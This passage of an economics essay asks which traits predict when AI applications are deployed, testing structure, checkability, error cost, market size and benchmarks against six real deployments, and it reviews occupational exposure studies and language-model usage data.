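The roughly 40,000 radiologists in the United States earn about $23 billion a year in total. They spend about 36% of their time reading images, so the work that image-reading AI could take over is worth about $8 billion a year. This is much less than American programmers earn in total, and doctors still sign off on most of the image reading.

| | AI that reads medical images |
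|---|---|
| First paid use | 1998 for CAD, about 2018 for deep learning |
| Unattended use | 2018 for diabetic eye disease, 2022 or soon after for normal chest X-rays in Europe |
| Majority use | By 2008 for CAD on American mammograms; by 2024 in British radiology departments, but probably not for most scans |
| Task environment | Standard files and narrow questions, but hospitals, scanners and patients vary |
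| Cost of an error | High for most scans, lower for yearly eye tests and check-ups of healthy people |
| Market size | About $8 billion a year in the United States |
| Human-level test results | 2016 for eye photographs, 2017 for pneumonia on chest X-rays |

If CAD counts, medical imaging had the first paid use of any of the deployments, eight years before the shelf-carrying robots. The later date is fairer to compare with the 2016 and 2017 test results, because those tests measured deep learning and CAD used an older technique.

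## How well each predictor ranks the deployments

Coding assistants were the last of the six deployments to go on sale but are the only one to have reached most of its market. A rule that ranks the six well at one milestone can therefore rank them badly at another, so each milestone has to be scored separately.

### The rules and the ratings

Each predictor needs a rule that someone else could apply and dispute:

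- Structure: 0 to 2 points for regularity plus 0 to 2 for boundedness, judged in the setting where the system actually worked. More points mean earlier deployment.
- Checkability: 0 to 2 points, with more points again meaning earlier deployment.
- Cost of an error: low, middle or high, with low going first.
- Market size: small (a few billion dollars a year), middle (roughly $8 billion to $20 billion) or large (over $100 billion), with large going first.
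- Benchmarks: the year in which systems reached human level on the field's leading test, with the earliest going first.

| Deployment | First paid use | Unattended use | Majority use | Structure | Checkability | Cost of an error | Market | Human level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shelf-carrying robots | 2006 | 2006 | No | 4 | 2 | Low | Small | No test |
| Mine trucks | 2008 | 2008 | No | 3 | 1 | Middle | Middle | No test |
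| Medical imaging | 2018 | 2018 | No | 2 | 0 | High | Middle | 2016 |
| Robotaxis | 2018 | 2020 | No | 1 | 0 | High | Large | 2024 |
| Item-picking robots | 2020 | 2020 | No | 1 | 1 | Low | Small | No result |
| Coding assistants | 2022 | 2025 | 2024 | 0 | 2 | Low | Large | 2024 |

In the table, the date for medical imaging is for deep learning rather than CAD, and the date for item picking is for picking from open containers rather than crowded shelves. Imaging is listed as not yet in majority use because AI probably reads only a minority of scans.

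Shelf-carrying robots get full marks for structure because the pods, squares and routes are all standard. Mine trucks lose a point for regularity because the pit moves and the weather changes. Medical images get one point for each half of the score, since the files are standard but scanners, patients and possible findings vary. Streets are regular enough for one point, but anything can enter them. An item-picking arm handles millions of different products, though within a bounded cell. Coding scores zero on both halves.

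The benchmark rule uses years because scores from different fields share no scale. For example, 81% on bug fixes can't be ranked against an F1 score of 0.435 on pneumonia. Human level is a common reference point, but an unreliable one. The year for coding assistants is a judgement, and the year for robotaxis comes from the service's own crash records, so no forecaster could have used it. Three of the six deployments have no year.

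Even for applications that have a year for their human-level result, that year poorly predicts when they are deployed. Medical imaging went on sale two years after its human-level result, coding assistants two years before theirs, and robotaxis six years before theirs.

### Counting the pairs

Six deployments make 15 pairs. For each pair, a predictor scores 1 if it puts the two in the order in which they really came, 0 if it reverses them, and ½ if either the ratings or the dates tie. Someone tossing a coin would average 7.5. Here is the full count for structure at first paid use:

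| Pair | Higher structure | On sale first | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shelf-carrying, mine trucks | Shelf-carrying | Shelf-carrying | 1 |
| Shelf-carrying, imaging | Shelf-carrying | Shelf-carrying | 1 |
| Shelf-carrying, robotaxis | Shelf-carrying | Shelf-carrying | 1 |
| Shelf-carrying, item-picking | Shelf-carrying | Shelf-carrying | 1 |
| Shelf-carrying, coding | Shelf-carrying | Shelf-carrying | 1 |
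| Mine trucks, imaging | Mine trucks | Mine trucks | 1 |
| Mine trucks, robotaxis | Mine trucks | Mine trucks | 1 |
| Mine trucks, item-picking | Mine trucks | Mine trucks | 1 |
| Mine trucks, coding | Mine trucks | Mine trucks | 1 |
| Imaging, robotaxis | Imaging | Tie | ½ |
| Imaging, item-picking | Imaging | Imaging | 1 |
| Imaging, coding | Imaging | Imaging | 1 |
| Robotaxis, item-picking | Tie | Robotaxis | ½ |
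| Robotaxis, coding | Robotaxis | Robotaxis | 1 |
| Item-picking, coding | Item-picking | Item-picking | 1 |
| Total | | | 14 |

The other counts work the same way. At majority use, only the five pairs that include coding assistants have an order, so the best possible score there is 5. A missing benchmark year counts as a tie.

| Predictor | First paid use (of 15) | Unattended use (of 15) | Majority use (of 5) |
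|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 14 | 14.5 | 0 |
| Structure plus checkability | 11 | 12 | 2 |
| Cost of an error | 7 | 7.5 | 4 |
| Market size | 5 | 4 | 4.5 |
| Structure, cost of an error and market size, weighted equally | 8.5 | 8 | 4.5 |
| Year of human-level result | 8 | 8.5 | 2 |
| Coin toss, on average | 7.5 | 7.5 | 2.5 |

Structure alone ranks the deployments almost perfectly at the first two milestones but gets every pair wrong at the third. Market size shows the opposite pattern. The three features combined do no better than benchmarks at the first two milestones and clearly better only at majority use, although they were expected to beat benchmarks.

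Adding checkability to structure makes the ranking less accurate at first paid use. Coding assistants rise from last place to a tie with imaging and item picking, although they went on sale after both, and robotaxis fall to last place, although they went on sale before item-picking robots. The same change makes the ranking more accurate at majority use. Whether "structure" includes quick checking therefore changes the result by three pairs at first paid use, and a forecaster who decided this after seeing the dates could pick whichever definition gave the better result.

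The cost of an error was expected to matter most for unattended use, but there it predicts the order no better than chance. Robotaxis and eye tests ran unattended years before anyone merged AI-written code without reading it. The rating also ignores the value of each task. If item picking is rated "high" instead of "low" because each pick saves so little, the score at first paid use rises from 7 to 9.

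Benchmarks depend even more on how the gaps are filled, because only three of the 15 pairs have a human-level year for both deployments. Treating tasks with no test as never having reached human level lowers the score at first paid use from 8 to 5.5. The score rises to 12.5 if shelf-carrying and haulage are assumed to be easy enough that machines would have passed a test early, and item picking is left without a pass. But the only evidence for those early passes is that machines were already doing the work, which is what the test was meant to predict.

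### What six deployments can show

The six deployments come from four applications, so they aren't independent. A random order of four applications is fully right once in 24 tries, or 4% of the time. If the six deployments were independent, a random order would get at most one pair wrong about once in 120 tries (six of the 720 possible orders).

That figure is for a single guess. Someone who tried 12 unrelated rules on four applications would have a 40% chance of getting at least one perfect ranking, since 1 − (23/24)^12 is 0.40. The rules in the table overlap, so they amount to fewer than 12 separate tries, but the definitions in each rule can be adjusted, which adds tries.

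The split cases add less evidence than the number of pairs suggests. Eight of the 15 pairs compare one of the two engineered sites, the warehouse grid or the mine, with one of the other four deployments. Structure ranks all eight correctly, but for the same reason, so they are closer to one observation than to eight. Among the other four deployments, structure ranks 5 of the 6 pairs correctly.

Capability could also explain the eight pairs. Shelf-carrying robots and haul trucks ran on floor markers, satellite positioning and central dispatch, all of which existed by the early 2000s. The other four deployments rely heavily on neural networks, which became good at recognising images only after 2012. Ranking the deployments by the year in which a sufficient method existed would get the same eight pairs right. The two explanations are connected, because fencing the site allowed the older methods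 to suffice.

The choice of dates matters too, though less. Counting CAD as the first paid use of medical imaging lowers the score for structure from 14 to 12.5, and basing the date for item picking on picking from crowded shelves lowers it to 13.

A more serious objection is that hindsight may have influenced the ratings. In 2013, before researchers had shown how badly networks trained at one hospital can do at another, a careful forecaster might well have given medical imaging four points out of four. That change alone would lower the score for structure to 12.5. Nobody can prove how they would have rated an application in advance, so predictions published in advance are fairer evidence.

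### Ratings from before the fact

In 2013 the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne published *The Future of Employment*, the best-known rating of jobs by their tasks. It is famous for putting 47% of American employment at high risk of automation. Their method had three steps:

1. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they labelled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not. The question was whether current equipment could do all of the job's tasks, given enough data. They chose the 70 they felt surest about.
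2. They described every occupation by nine traits from a US government database. These cover dexterity and cramped spaces, originality and knowledge of the arts, and social skills such as negotiation.
3. A statistical model learned how the traits related to the labels and gave each of 702 occupations a probability.

Frey and Osborne tested their model by fitting it to half of the labels and predicting the other half, which gave an AUC of 0.894. This shows that the labels follow consistently from the traits, but not that they are true. *Opening the Frey/Osborne Black Box* (2016) describes how the scores for all other jobs depend on their distance from the 70 labelled jobs. American Action Forum's *Understanding job loss predictions from artificial intelligence* objects that choosing jobs everyone agrees on doesn't remove a bias everyone shares.

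The paper's probabilities can still serve as a forecast of order, because Frey and Osborne suggest reading them as a rough timeline, with the highest scores automated first. Driverless mine trucks and shelf-carrying robots were already at work in 2013, and the paper mentions the mining company Rio Tinto's driverless vehicles and Kiva's floor stickers. Excluding these two deployments leaves four, which form six pairs.

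Felten, Raj and Seamans (2017) later made a rival forecast from benchmarks. Their draft paper, *Linking Advances in Artificial Intelligence to Skills, Occupations, and Industries*, measured how fast scores had risen in 16 categories of AI test and linked each category to the abilities that jobs require. They set progress to zero where the data were thin, including for writing computer programs and for detecting pedestrians from a self-driving car. The benchmark record therefore provided no information about driving or code in December 2017, a year before Waymo began charging for rides.

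*A Method to Link Advances in Artificial Intelligence to Occupational Abilities* (Felten, Raj and Seamans, 2018) checked its estimates for 2010 to 2015 against the government's planned revisions of job descriptions. In the paper's draft version, the correlation between the two was 0.07, which was statistically significant but accounts for only about half of one percent of the variation.

The newer measure is forward-looking. Felten, Raj and Seamans (2021), in *Occupational, industry, and geographic exposure to artificial intelligence*, asked online workers how closely ten kinds of AI application, such as image recognition and translation, relate to 52 human abilities. Adding up the ten answers gives each ability an exposure A. An occupation's score is the average over its abilities, weighted by how much the job uses each one (L) and how important it is (I):

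exposure = Σ(A × L × I) / Σ(L × I)

The division can change an occupation's rating a great deal. Surgeons use a broad range of abilities, and without the division they had the third-highest exposure of all occupations, 3.28 standard deviations above the mean. With it they ranked 387th, slightly below the mean. Felten and colleagues have a sound reason for dividing, since jobs that use many abilities would otherwise look exposed merely for being broad.

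These are the published ratings that most closely match the four jobs. Frey and Osborne's ratings are probabilities, while the 2021 measure ranks industries or occupations.

| Deployment | Frey and Osborne | Felten and colleagues, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Robotaxis | Taxi drivers, 0.89 | Truck transportation, 16th-lowest industry |
| Item-picking robots | Stock clerks and order fillers, 0.64 | Warehousing and storage, 6th-lowest industry |
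| Coding assistants | Computer programmers, 0.48 | Software publishers, 9th-highest industry |
| Medical imaging | Physicians and surgeons, 0.0042 | Surgeons, 52nd percentile of occupations |

The matches are loose. Surgeons don't read scans for a living, and a trucking industry employs more than drivers. The six pairs come out like this:

| Pair | Frey and Osborne's order | Felten and colleagues' order | On sale first | Unattended first | Majority first |
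|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxis, item-picking | Robotaxis | Robotaxis | Robotaxis | Tie | Neither |
| Robotaxis, coding | Robotaxis | Coding | Robotaxis | Robotaxis | Coding |
| Robotaxis, imaging | Robotaxis | Imaging | Tie | Imaging | Neither |
| Item-picking, coding | Item-picking | Coding | Item-picking | Item-picking | Coding |
| Item-picking, imaging | Item-picking | Imaging | Imaging | Imaging | Neither |
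| Coding, imaging | Coding | Coding | Imaging | Imaging | Coding |

Frey and Osborne's ratings rank 3.5 of 6 pairs correctly at first paid use and 2.5 of 6 at unattended use, where random guessing would average 3. At majority use they get one of three pairs right. The structure ratings, which were made for this comparison with the dates already known, score 5 at first paid use and 5.5 at unattended use on the same pairs. Some of that gap is probably due to hindsight, and some arises because Frey and Osborne rated whole jobs on dexterity, creativity and social skill. Their near-zero rating for doctors predicted that doctors would keep their jobs, and radiologists have kept theirs.

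The ratings also cover the two split cases. Hand movers of freight and stock scored 0.85 and order fillers 0.64, so the paper correctly ranked carrying ahead of picking. It ranked driving in reverse order. Mine shuttle car operators, who work underground, scored 0.37 and heavy truck drivers 0.79, both below taxi drivers. The choice of nearest occupation is often a matter of judgment. If hand packers (0.38) stand in for item picking, the order of picking and programming reverses and the score at first paid use falls to 2.5.

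The text and the scores don't always agree either. Frey and Osborne wrote that the work of software engineers "may soon largely be computerisable", but their model gave application software developers a 0.042 probability of computerisation.

The 2021 measure scores 2.5 at both first paid use and unattended use, and gets all three pairs right at majority use. It appeared in May 2021, a month before GitHub previewed Copilot, so it was a forecast for coding, but robotaxis, imaging software and picking arms were already on sale. Its ten applications do not include writing code, though. Software scored high because the method gives high exposure to nearly all work that depends on reasoning, a general reason that applies equally to accounting.

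A third predictor comes from *What Can Machines Learn, and What Does It Mean for Occupations* (Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock, 2018), in which online workers rated 2,069 work activities against 23 statements about suitability for machine learning, on a five-point scale. The paper lists only the five highest and five lowest occupations, and drivers, warehouse workers, programmers and radiologists are in neither group. Half of all occupations score between 3.40 and 3.50, so finer ranks would mean little. The rubric covers technical feasibility but not cost, law or custom, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that adoption may not follow their ranking.

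### Surveys of AI researchers

In a 2016 survey of 352 machine-learning researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median forecasts were that AI would drive trucks by 2027 and work as a surgeon by 2053. In a 2022 survey of 738 researchers that Epoch AI summarises, the median forecast for automating all of a truck driver's tasks was ten years, or about 2032. The forecast date for truck driving was therefore about five years later in the second survey, although the two surveys may not have asked exactly the same question.

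Both surveys asked about drivers, surgeons, shop workers and AI researchers, so they allow at most one comparison here, between driving and medicine. The 2016 forecasts predicted that drivers would be automated long before surgeons. Robotaxis and imaging software went on sale in the same year, and the eye test ran unattended two years before the taxis did. But surgery is harder to automate than reading a photograph of the retina, so the prediction about drivers and surgeons may still prove right.

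Forecasts of the total share of tasks that AI could do are even less useful for ranking deployments. In another survey, 203 people at machine-learning conferences in 2018 predicted what this share would be within ten years, and their answers ranged from 10% to 100%.

### How little the ratings agree

The two AI ratings that agree most closely are the 2018 ratings by Brynjolfsson and colleagues and by Felten and colleagues, which share 8% of their variance. If the scores follow a bell curve, these two ratings would put about 59 of every 100 pairs of occupations in the same order, compared with 50 by chance. Epoch AI found no correlation between the other AI ratings.

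The predictors rank some jobs very differently. Concierges tie for the highest suitability for machine learning in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' list, but are one of the 70 jobs that Frey and Osborne labelled as not automatable. Plasterers are among the five least suitable jobs in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' list, but Frey and Osborne give them a 0.84 probability of automation. Telemarketers are among the most automatable jobs for Frey and Osborne, but the second least affected in Felten and colleagues' 2017 draft.

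Part of the disagreement reflects the technology available when each measure was made. *Workers' exposure to AI* (2026), a research brief, notes that older measures pointed to routine, low-paid work, while newer ones point to analytical and managerial jobs. Raters seem to extrapolate from what machines have most recently learned to do, which helps predict deployments over the next two years but may not over the next twenty.

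It may also be too early for a final judgment on some of these forecasts, such as one from 2013. *Exposure of occupations to technologies of the fourth industrial revolution* (2021), which rates jobs by the text of patents, finds a possible negative effect on job growth 10 to 20 years after companies file the patents.

One result in Epoch AI's review favours structure over expert opinion. Workers in jobs that Frey and Osborne rated as highly automatable did report more automation later, but the rating added no information once researchers accounted for features such as whether equipment sets the pace of the work. Machine-paced work is highly regular. The finding mostly concerns older kinds of automation, so it is weaker evidence that structure predicts the deployment of AI applications such as chatbots.

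### Regulation, payment, hardware and the person in the loop

Regulation could explain the late arrival of robotaxis without reference to structure. Suppose we rank deployments by how much outside permission they need. Warehouse robots and coding assistants need almost none, mine trucks must follow safety rules on a private site, and robotaxis and diagnostic software need government approval before they can operate without a person. This ranking is identical to the one for the cost of an error, so it gets the same scores, 7 and 7.5. These six cases can't separate the two explanations, because governments regulate most heavily where mistakes hurt people. Comparing places that regulate the same application differently works better. For example, Britain bans autonomous X-ray reports, while other European countries allow them.

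Payment rules matter in only one of the six, medical imaging, where they helped CAD to spread. They can't order the other five.

The need for new hardware is a stronger rival predictor. Coding assistants and imaging software run on computers that customers already have, while the other four deployments need vehicles or robots. Ranking software first gets only 5 pairs right at first paid use and 5.5 at unattended use, but 4.5 of 5 at majority use, as good as market size. A company can give a million programmers a new tool in a week, but to supply a million robots it has to build them. Frey and Osborne cite a fall in robot prices of about 10% a year, which halves the price in under seven years, but fleets still take years to replace.

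The last rival predictor is whether a person checks each output. A programmer can read a suggestion before accepting it, and a radiologist can look at a scan again, so both tools could be sold while they still made many mistakes. Nobody can approve each turn of a steering wheel this way, and a safety driver costs as much as a taxi driver. This explains why coding assistants sold two years before they reached human level on a test. It also explains why they took three years to go from sale to unattended use, while shelf-carrying robots and mine trucks, which had to work alone to be worth buying, were unattended from the start.

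Whether a checker is available doesn't explain the order of deployment among machines that work alone. The machines in the warehouse grid, the mine and the city street all had to work without a checker, and those in more structured environments were still deployed earlier.

### Why structure and market size are hard to separate

Firms often pay to add structure to a task's environment. Frey and Osborne describe how the assembly line turned the varied work of an artisan's shop into repetitive steps, and how builders, particularly in Japan, move construction work into factories, where robots don't have to cope with weather and irregular sites. Firms redesign a workplace this way only when there is enough work to pay for it, as with the lamps and clamps in the weld example.

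The four points for shelf-carrying robots partly measure how much walking the robots could save. Rating the settings as they were before anyone altered them gives a cleaner test. An ordinary warehouse with people in the aisles and an open pit with staffed trucks might each get two points. With those ratings, structure scores 12.5 at first paid use and 13 at unattended use. Both scores are still high, but these ratings, too, come from someone who knows the dates.

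The relevant market size here is the volume of work at one site under one owner. The table lists total market size, which doesn't measure this. Robotaxis have a far larger total market, but it's spread over streets that no taxi company owns.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues expect something similar for machine learning itself. If managers and entrepreneurs apply the technology where they can make the most money, they will start with suitable tasks that have a large wage bill. Tasks with large markets then become more suitable, as AI laboratories' investment in coding suggests.

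All of this should make structure and market size rise together, but among the six deployments they tend to move in opposite directions. In nine of the 15 pairs, the deployment with more structure has the smaller market, and in only two does it have the larger one. The selection of cases can produce this pattern by itself. Suppose structure and market size each take the values 0, 2 or 4 with equal probability, independently of each other, and a firm deploys a system only when they add up to at least 4. The average market score is then 4 among deployed tasks with a structure of 0, 3 among those with a structure of 2, and 2 among those with a structure of 4. Market size falls as structure rises because tasks that score low on both are never deployed.

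Market size scores poorly at first paid use partly because the list contains only successful deployments. To measure the effect of market size, a researcher would need the tasks that firms considered automating but didn't, as at small mines that kept their drivers or warehouses that never bought a grid.

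## What usage data show across thousands of work tasks

Six deployments are too few to separate the effects of the predictors. Usage records for language models (AI systems that work with text, such as ChatGPT and Claude) cover thousands of tasks, and nobody picked the tasks to suit a theory of deployment. But these records are a narrower measure than the three milestones, because they show how often people use AI for a task at one point in time, usually with a person reading the answer, and not when that use began.

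### How a conversation becomes a task

Most of these studies start from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what people do at work. Svanberg and colleagues took their vision tasks from it, and Frey and Osborne took their nine traits from it. O\*NET lists 18,796 tasks under 923 occupations. Software developers have 17 tasks, including modifying existing software to fix errors, adapt it to new hardware or improve its performance. Workers surveyed for O\*NET rate how important each task is in their job.

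A chat carries no task label, so researchers have to attach one. Somerstep, Guha and colleagues (2026), in *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability*, did this with 3.2 million public conversations between users and ChatGPT models:

1. They removed duplicates and chats in other languages than English, which left about 1.67 million.
2. A language model sorted out the chats that had nothing to do with work, 53% of the remainder.
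3. The same model summarised each remaining chat as a single request.
4. An embedding model turned every summary and every O\*NET task into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The three tasks nearest to each summary became candidates.
5. Another language model dropped the candidates that did not really overlap with the request. About 668,000 chats kept at least one task.

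Matching a chat to work tasks identifies a kind of work, but the person's job remains a guess. If someone asks for a polite email to a customer who pays late, the nearest tasks might belong to a bill collector, a bookkeeper and a sales representative. Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, matched chats to O\*NET's 2,087 broader work activities because accuracy was considerably lower for single tasks. In a small hand-checked sample, about nine in ten of their matches were correct.

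### Feasible tasks that see little use

In March 2026 Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic published a measure called observed exposure. It combines O\*NET, Claude's usage records, and ratings that Tyna Eloundou and colleagues made in 2023. In those ratings, a task scores 1 if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes, 0.5 if that would need extra software built on the model, and 0 otherwise.

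A task counts as covered if Claude's usage records contain enough work-related use of it and its rating is above 0. It gets full weight if people hand the whole task to Claude and half weight if they work on it with Claude. A job's score, called its observed exposure, is the average over its tasks, weighted by the time each takes. For example, a hypothetical letting agent might spend 30% of the week on routine enquiries that Claude now answers, 20% on writing listings with Claude's help and 50% on showing flats. The agent's observed exposure would be 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 40%.

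Massenkoff and McCrory found that 97% of Claude use fell on tasks rated 0.5 or 1. That figure means more beside the share of all tasks with each rating, which Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, report:

| Rating from 2023 | Share of O\*NET tasks | Share of Claude use | Use relative to number of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: a language model alone is enough | 13.5% | 68% | 5.0 |
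| 0.5: needs extra software | 41.4% | 29% | 0.7 |
| 0: no large saving | 45.1% | 3% | 0.07 |

Tasks that need extra software get less than their share of use, although the raters thought AI could speed them up as much as other tasks. This fits the break-even formula, in which the fixed cost of fitting a system to its setting (F) holds back deployment.

People also don't use language models for many tasks the models could do. In computer and mathematical occupations, 94% of tasks were rated feasible for language models, but observed exposure was only 33%. Observed exposure was 75% for computer programmers, the highest of any occupation, and 67% for data entry keyers. About 30% of American workers had jobs with no observed exposure.

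Part of the gap between 94% and 33% arises because tasks that people do together with Claude get half weight. If people did every covered task this way, a score of 33% would mean that they used Claude for 66% of the work. That would still leave a gap of 28 percentage points in the occupations that use AI most.

Capability therefore looks necessary for use but not sufficient. Eloundou and colleagues gave their top rating to the task of authorising drug refills and passing prescription details to pharmacies, but Massenkoff and McCrory never saw Claude do it. They suggest that legal constraints, special software and the need for human checking slow such uses, and that some ratings may overstate what the models could do.

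The 97% figure is weaker evidence for the "necessary" half of the conclusion than it appears. A chatbot can't prune a tree, so people were bound to use chatbots mostly for tasks that raters thought suitable for text. The published measure of observed exposure also assigns zero to every task rated 0, regardless of recorded use, so any correlation between that measure and the ratings partly results from how the measure is defined.

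Mouchel and colleagues looked only at tasks rated 0.5 or 1 to test whether the ratings predict which possible tasks people use AI for. The ratings distinguished used tasks from unused ones with an AUC of 0.543, barely better than chance (0.5). The old ratings separate possible tasks from impossible ones, but they hardly predict which possible tasks people take up first. This result is compatible with the table because a few heavily used tasks, many of them in programming, make up most of the volume.

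Wan and colleagues reached a similar result with a different estimate of capability. They had a language model simulate a worker, break each task into steps and estimate how much time a chatbot would save on each step. Of the 7,159 tasks with an estimated saving of at least 25%, 79.4% had little or no Claude use. Use was about a quarter as common among tasks with smaller estimated savings, so the estimates have some predictive power. The simulated workers cited physical work as an obstacle most often. Among the obstacles that better models would not remove, privacy rules and companies' closed software systems mattered most. A model generated these explanations, so they are only hypotheses about why people don't use AI.

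### Routine tasks and older software

If AI reached regular work first, repetitive tasks should account for much of its recorded use. In *What Work is AI Actually Doing?*, Agarwal, Agarwal and Rana (2025) looked for this pattern in four million Claude conversations. They had a language model score 3,514 tasks from 1 to 10 on 35 traits, then calculated the rank correlation between each trait and the tasks' shares of conversations. Rank correlations compare the order of two lists and run from −1 to 1.

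| Trait | Rank correlation with Claude use |
|---|---|
| Generating ideas | 0.173 |
| Processing information | 0.157 |
| Originality | 0.151 |
| Frequent repetition | −0.131 |
| Predictable outcomes | −0.135 |

The correlations have the opposite signs from those the regularity hypothesis predicts, but they are tiny. Even the largest accounts for only 3% of the variation in ranks. Because 5% of the tasks attracted 59% of the conversations, a few popular tasks can also produce what looks like a general pattern.

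The result could mean that regularity does not help language models, or that older software had already taken over the regular work. Autor, Levy and Murnane found that computers were taking over such work from the 1970s on. A payroll department that bought a payroll program in 1995 has no reason to ask a chatbot to add up hours. Agarwal and colleagues mention this explanation and two others. Firms may automate repetitive tasks by connecting their own software to a model instead of chatting with it, or the tasks may not yet be worth the effort of automating.

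Massenkoff and McCrory's figures somewhat support the idea that repetitive work goes through connected software. Their measure includes use through such software and gives automated use full weight. Customer service representatives and data entry keyers, whose work is repetitive, rank near the top. The work that people hand over entirely may therefore be more regular than the work they do with AI's help. However, this evidence comes from a few occupations, and programmers, whose work is not regular, rank first.

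The sample is a bigger problem for any conclusion about regularity, because Agarwal and colleagues' data contain only tasks with some recorded use, fewer than one in five of those in O\*NET. Leaving out the unused tasks can reverse a relationship. Suppose people use AI for 60 of 100 repetitive tasks, with 10 conversations each, and for 20 of 100 varied tasks, with 15 each. Among tasks with some use, the varied ones average more conversations, 15 compared with 10. Across all 200 tasks, the repetitive ones average more, 6 compared with 3. The real data could be biased in either direction.

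O\*NET also records how automated each job already is, so researchers could go beyond one-variable correlations and compare regular and irregular tasks in jobs with the same amount of older automation.

Evidence from one profession suggests that AI is used more for regular tasks. *LLM-Assisted Empirical Software Engineering* (2026), a review of how researchers who study software use language models, found that they mostly use them to classify, filter and evaluate material, tasks with bounded answers such as a label or a score. The review interprets this as a match between capability and risk, since mistakes in these tasks are easy to detect and do little damage to a study, while mistakes in interpreting interviews are hard to spot. Bounded answers, easily detected mistakes and limited damage occur together in these tasks, so the review can't show which of them matters.

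### An index of what AI can practise

The index by Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink is the most direct attempt to turn Karpathy's verifiability argument into numbers. Besides verification, ease of simulation and variety, its eight traits cover whether the system can observe what it needs, how long the chain of decisions is, how quickly and finely feedback arrives, whether software can reach the necessary tools, and whether the work leaves a product that someone can inspect. Scores run from 1 to 10, and the average S becomes an index from 0 to 100:

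index = 100 × (S − 1) / 9

A task that averages 5.5 gets 50, while physical tasks stay at 0.

The index and Eloundou and colleagues' ratings score some occupations differently. Power plant operators and railroad conductors score high on the index because their instruments show results immediately, but low on the ratings because they write little. Chief executives and musicians score low on the index because no computer can grade the results of their work, but high on the ratings because a chatbot can save them time. The two measures have a correlation of 0.912 across all occupations but only 0.379 for tasks that need no physical work, so much of the agreement comes from both placing manual jobs at the bottom.

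Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink list a comparison with actual adoption as a next step. They also say that wages, scale and the fixed cost of building a practice environment determine when a firm automates a task.

Lee, Cheon and Kim (2026), in *Who Delegates to AI?*, have since tested an earlier version of the index against a proxy for use. They collected about 888,000 "skill" files, which are written instructions that programmers and others publish on GitHub to tell an AI agent how to do a particular job. They then measured how close in meaning each O\*NET task was to the files, and gave high scores to occupations whose tasks resembled many skills.

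That score had a rank correlation of 0.562 with the practice index, 0.469 with a version of Eloundou and colleagues' ratings, and 0.256 with observed Claude use. Frey and Osborne's ratings did far worse. Lee and colleagues compared the jobs rated high-risk in 2013 with the half of jobs scoring highest on skills. Of the jobs in at least one of these groups, a third were in both, which is about the overlap expected between two unrelated halves of a list.

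A correlation of 0.562 is the best evidence so far that people tend to build automation for tasks a machine can practise. But manual jobs may again account for much of it, since roofers, dental hygienists and tire builders are near the bottom of both lists. A published file also shows only that someone wrote instructions. The people who publish these files are mostly technically skilled early adopters, who are likely to describe work like their own, and computer programmers do rank first.

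### Better ratings, same order

Mouchel and colleagues tried to improve on the 2023 ratings by having seven openly available models rate every O\*NET task. They gave the models recent news and research passages, along with facts about the workplace, such as how much responsibility the worker has for other people's safety. They then weighted the seven models to fit Claude's usage records.

Across 756 occupations, the new index had a correlation of 0.686 with observed exposure, against 0.640 for the old ratings. The size of this gain is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.009 to 0.081. The new index explained 47% of the variance, against 41% for the old ratings. The rank correlation, which matters for predicting an order, barely changed, from 0.701 to 0.702, even though the new index had the benefit of three years of better models, more evidence and fitting to the outcome itself.

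A rank correlation of 0.7 is still far higher than most of the agreements among earlier ratings. It is also easy to explain, because people use AI in desk jobs but not in manual ones, and because the measure of use includes those ratings as a filter.

### Test scores and realistic work

A benchmark can fail to predict AI use because it does not resemble real work, or because AI can succeed at real work without being used. Wan and colleagues address the first problem, noting that mathematics and coding take up 39.7% of the effort that goes into benchmarks but cover only 3.5% of American jobs. Professionals in 44 occupations wrote the tasks in OpenAI's GDPval, which is closer to real work. Wan and colleagues estimate that it cost more than $500,000 to build.

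Their own alternative cost less than $1,000. One language model plays a worker and writes the questions, and another grades the answers. The scores had an average rank correlation of 0.67 with GDPval scores for the same occupations, and in most comparisons they predicted GDPval at least as well as generic benchmarks did. A generic benchmark gives a model the same score for every occupation, so this comparison concerns which model does better in a given job. A buyer can use it to choose between two models, but it gives no information on whether accountants or architects will adopt AI first.

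*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) does compare jobs. The first version, in March, covered some 3,000 tasks, and the July version covers more than 6,000. All are at least partly text-based and were chosen because a model predicted that AI would save at least 10% of the time. Each of 41 language models did a share of the tasks. People with experience of the job then gave the answers more than 60,000 ratings on a scale from 1 to 9, where 7 means that a manager would accept the work without edits.

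The models scored 7 or more in 60% of cases and got the top mark, meaning better than an average worker, in 27%. The success rate was only about 6.6 points lower for tasks that take a person ten times as long. Anthropic had also found in January 2026 that Claude's success falls as tasks get longer.

Success varied much less between jobs than use did, so it can't by itself explain the differences in use. Success rates ranged from 49.8% for legal work to 69.0% for installation, maintenance and repair, while use ranged from zero to 75%. Motorcycle mechanics belong to the group with the highest success rate but had no recorded Claude use, probably because text makes up little of their day and they have little to gain.

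A 60% success rate means a 40% failure rate, slightly above the 36% that the invoice firm in the earlier example could tolerate. The best models had got below 36% by the third quarter of 2025, when their success rate passed 70% on tasks of an hour and a half. Mertens and colleagues project success rates of 88% to 97% by 2030 if progress continues at the same pace, with failures halving every 2.2 to 2.8 years. Cutting the failure rate from 3% to the 0.017% required for the weld inspection would take more than seven further halvings, or 16 to 21 years. This calculation is crude, because a manager's rejection is not the same as an uncaught error and AI may speed up its own development. But it illustrates what Mertens and colleagues expected in the March version, that near-perfect performance would take considerably longer and matter most in tasks with low tolerance for errors.

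### Prices, pay and the cost of an error

The price of running the model seems to matter little. Anthropic (2025) studied firms that call Claude directly from their software and pay by the amount of text. Tasks typical of computer occupations dominated use, even though they cost over 50% more than sales tasks. Across all tasks, the more expensive ones were used more. In the break-even formula, c is much smaller than w. If a call costs 10 cents and saves $5 of work, a 50% higher price reduces the gain only from $4.90 to $4.85.

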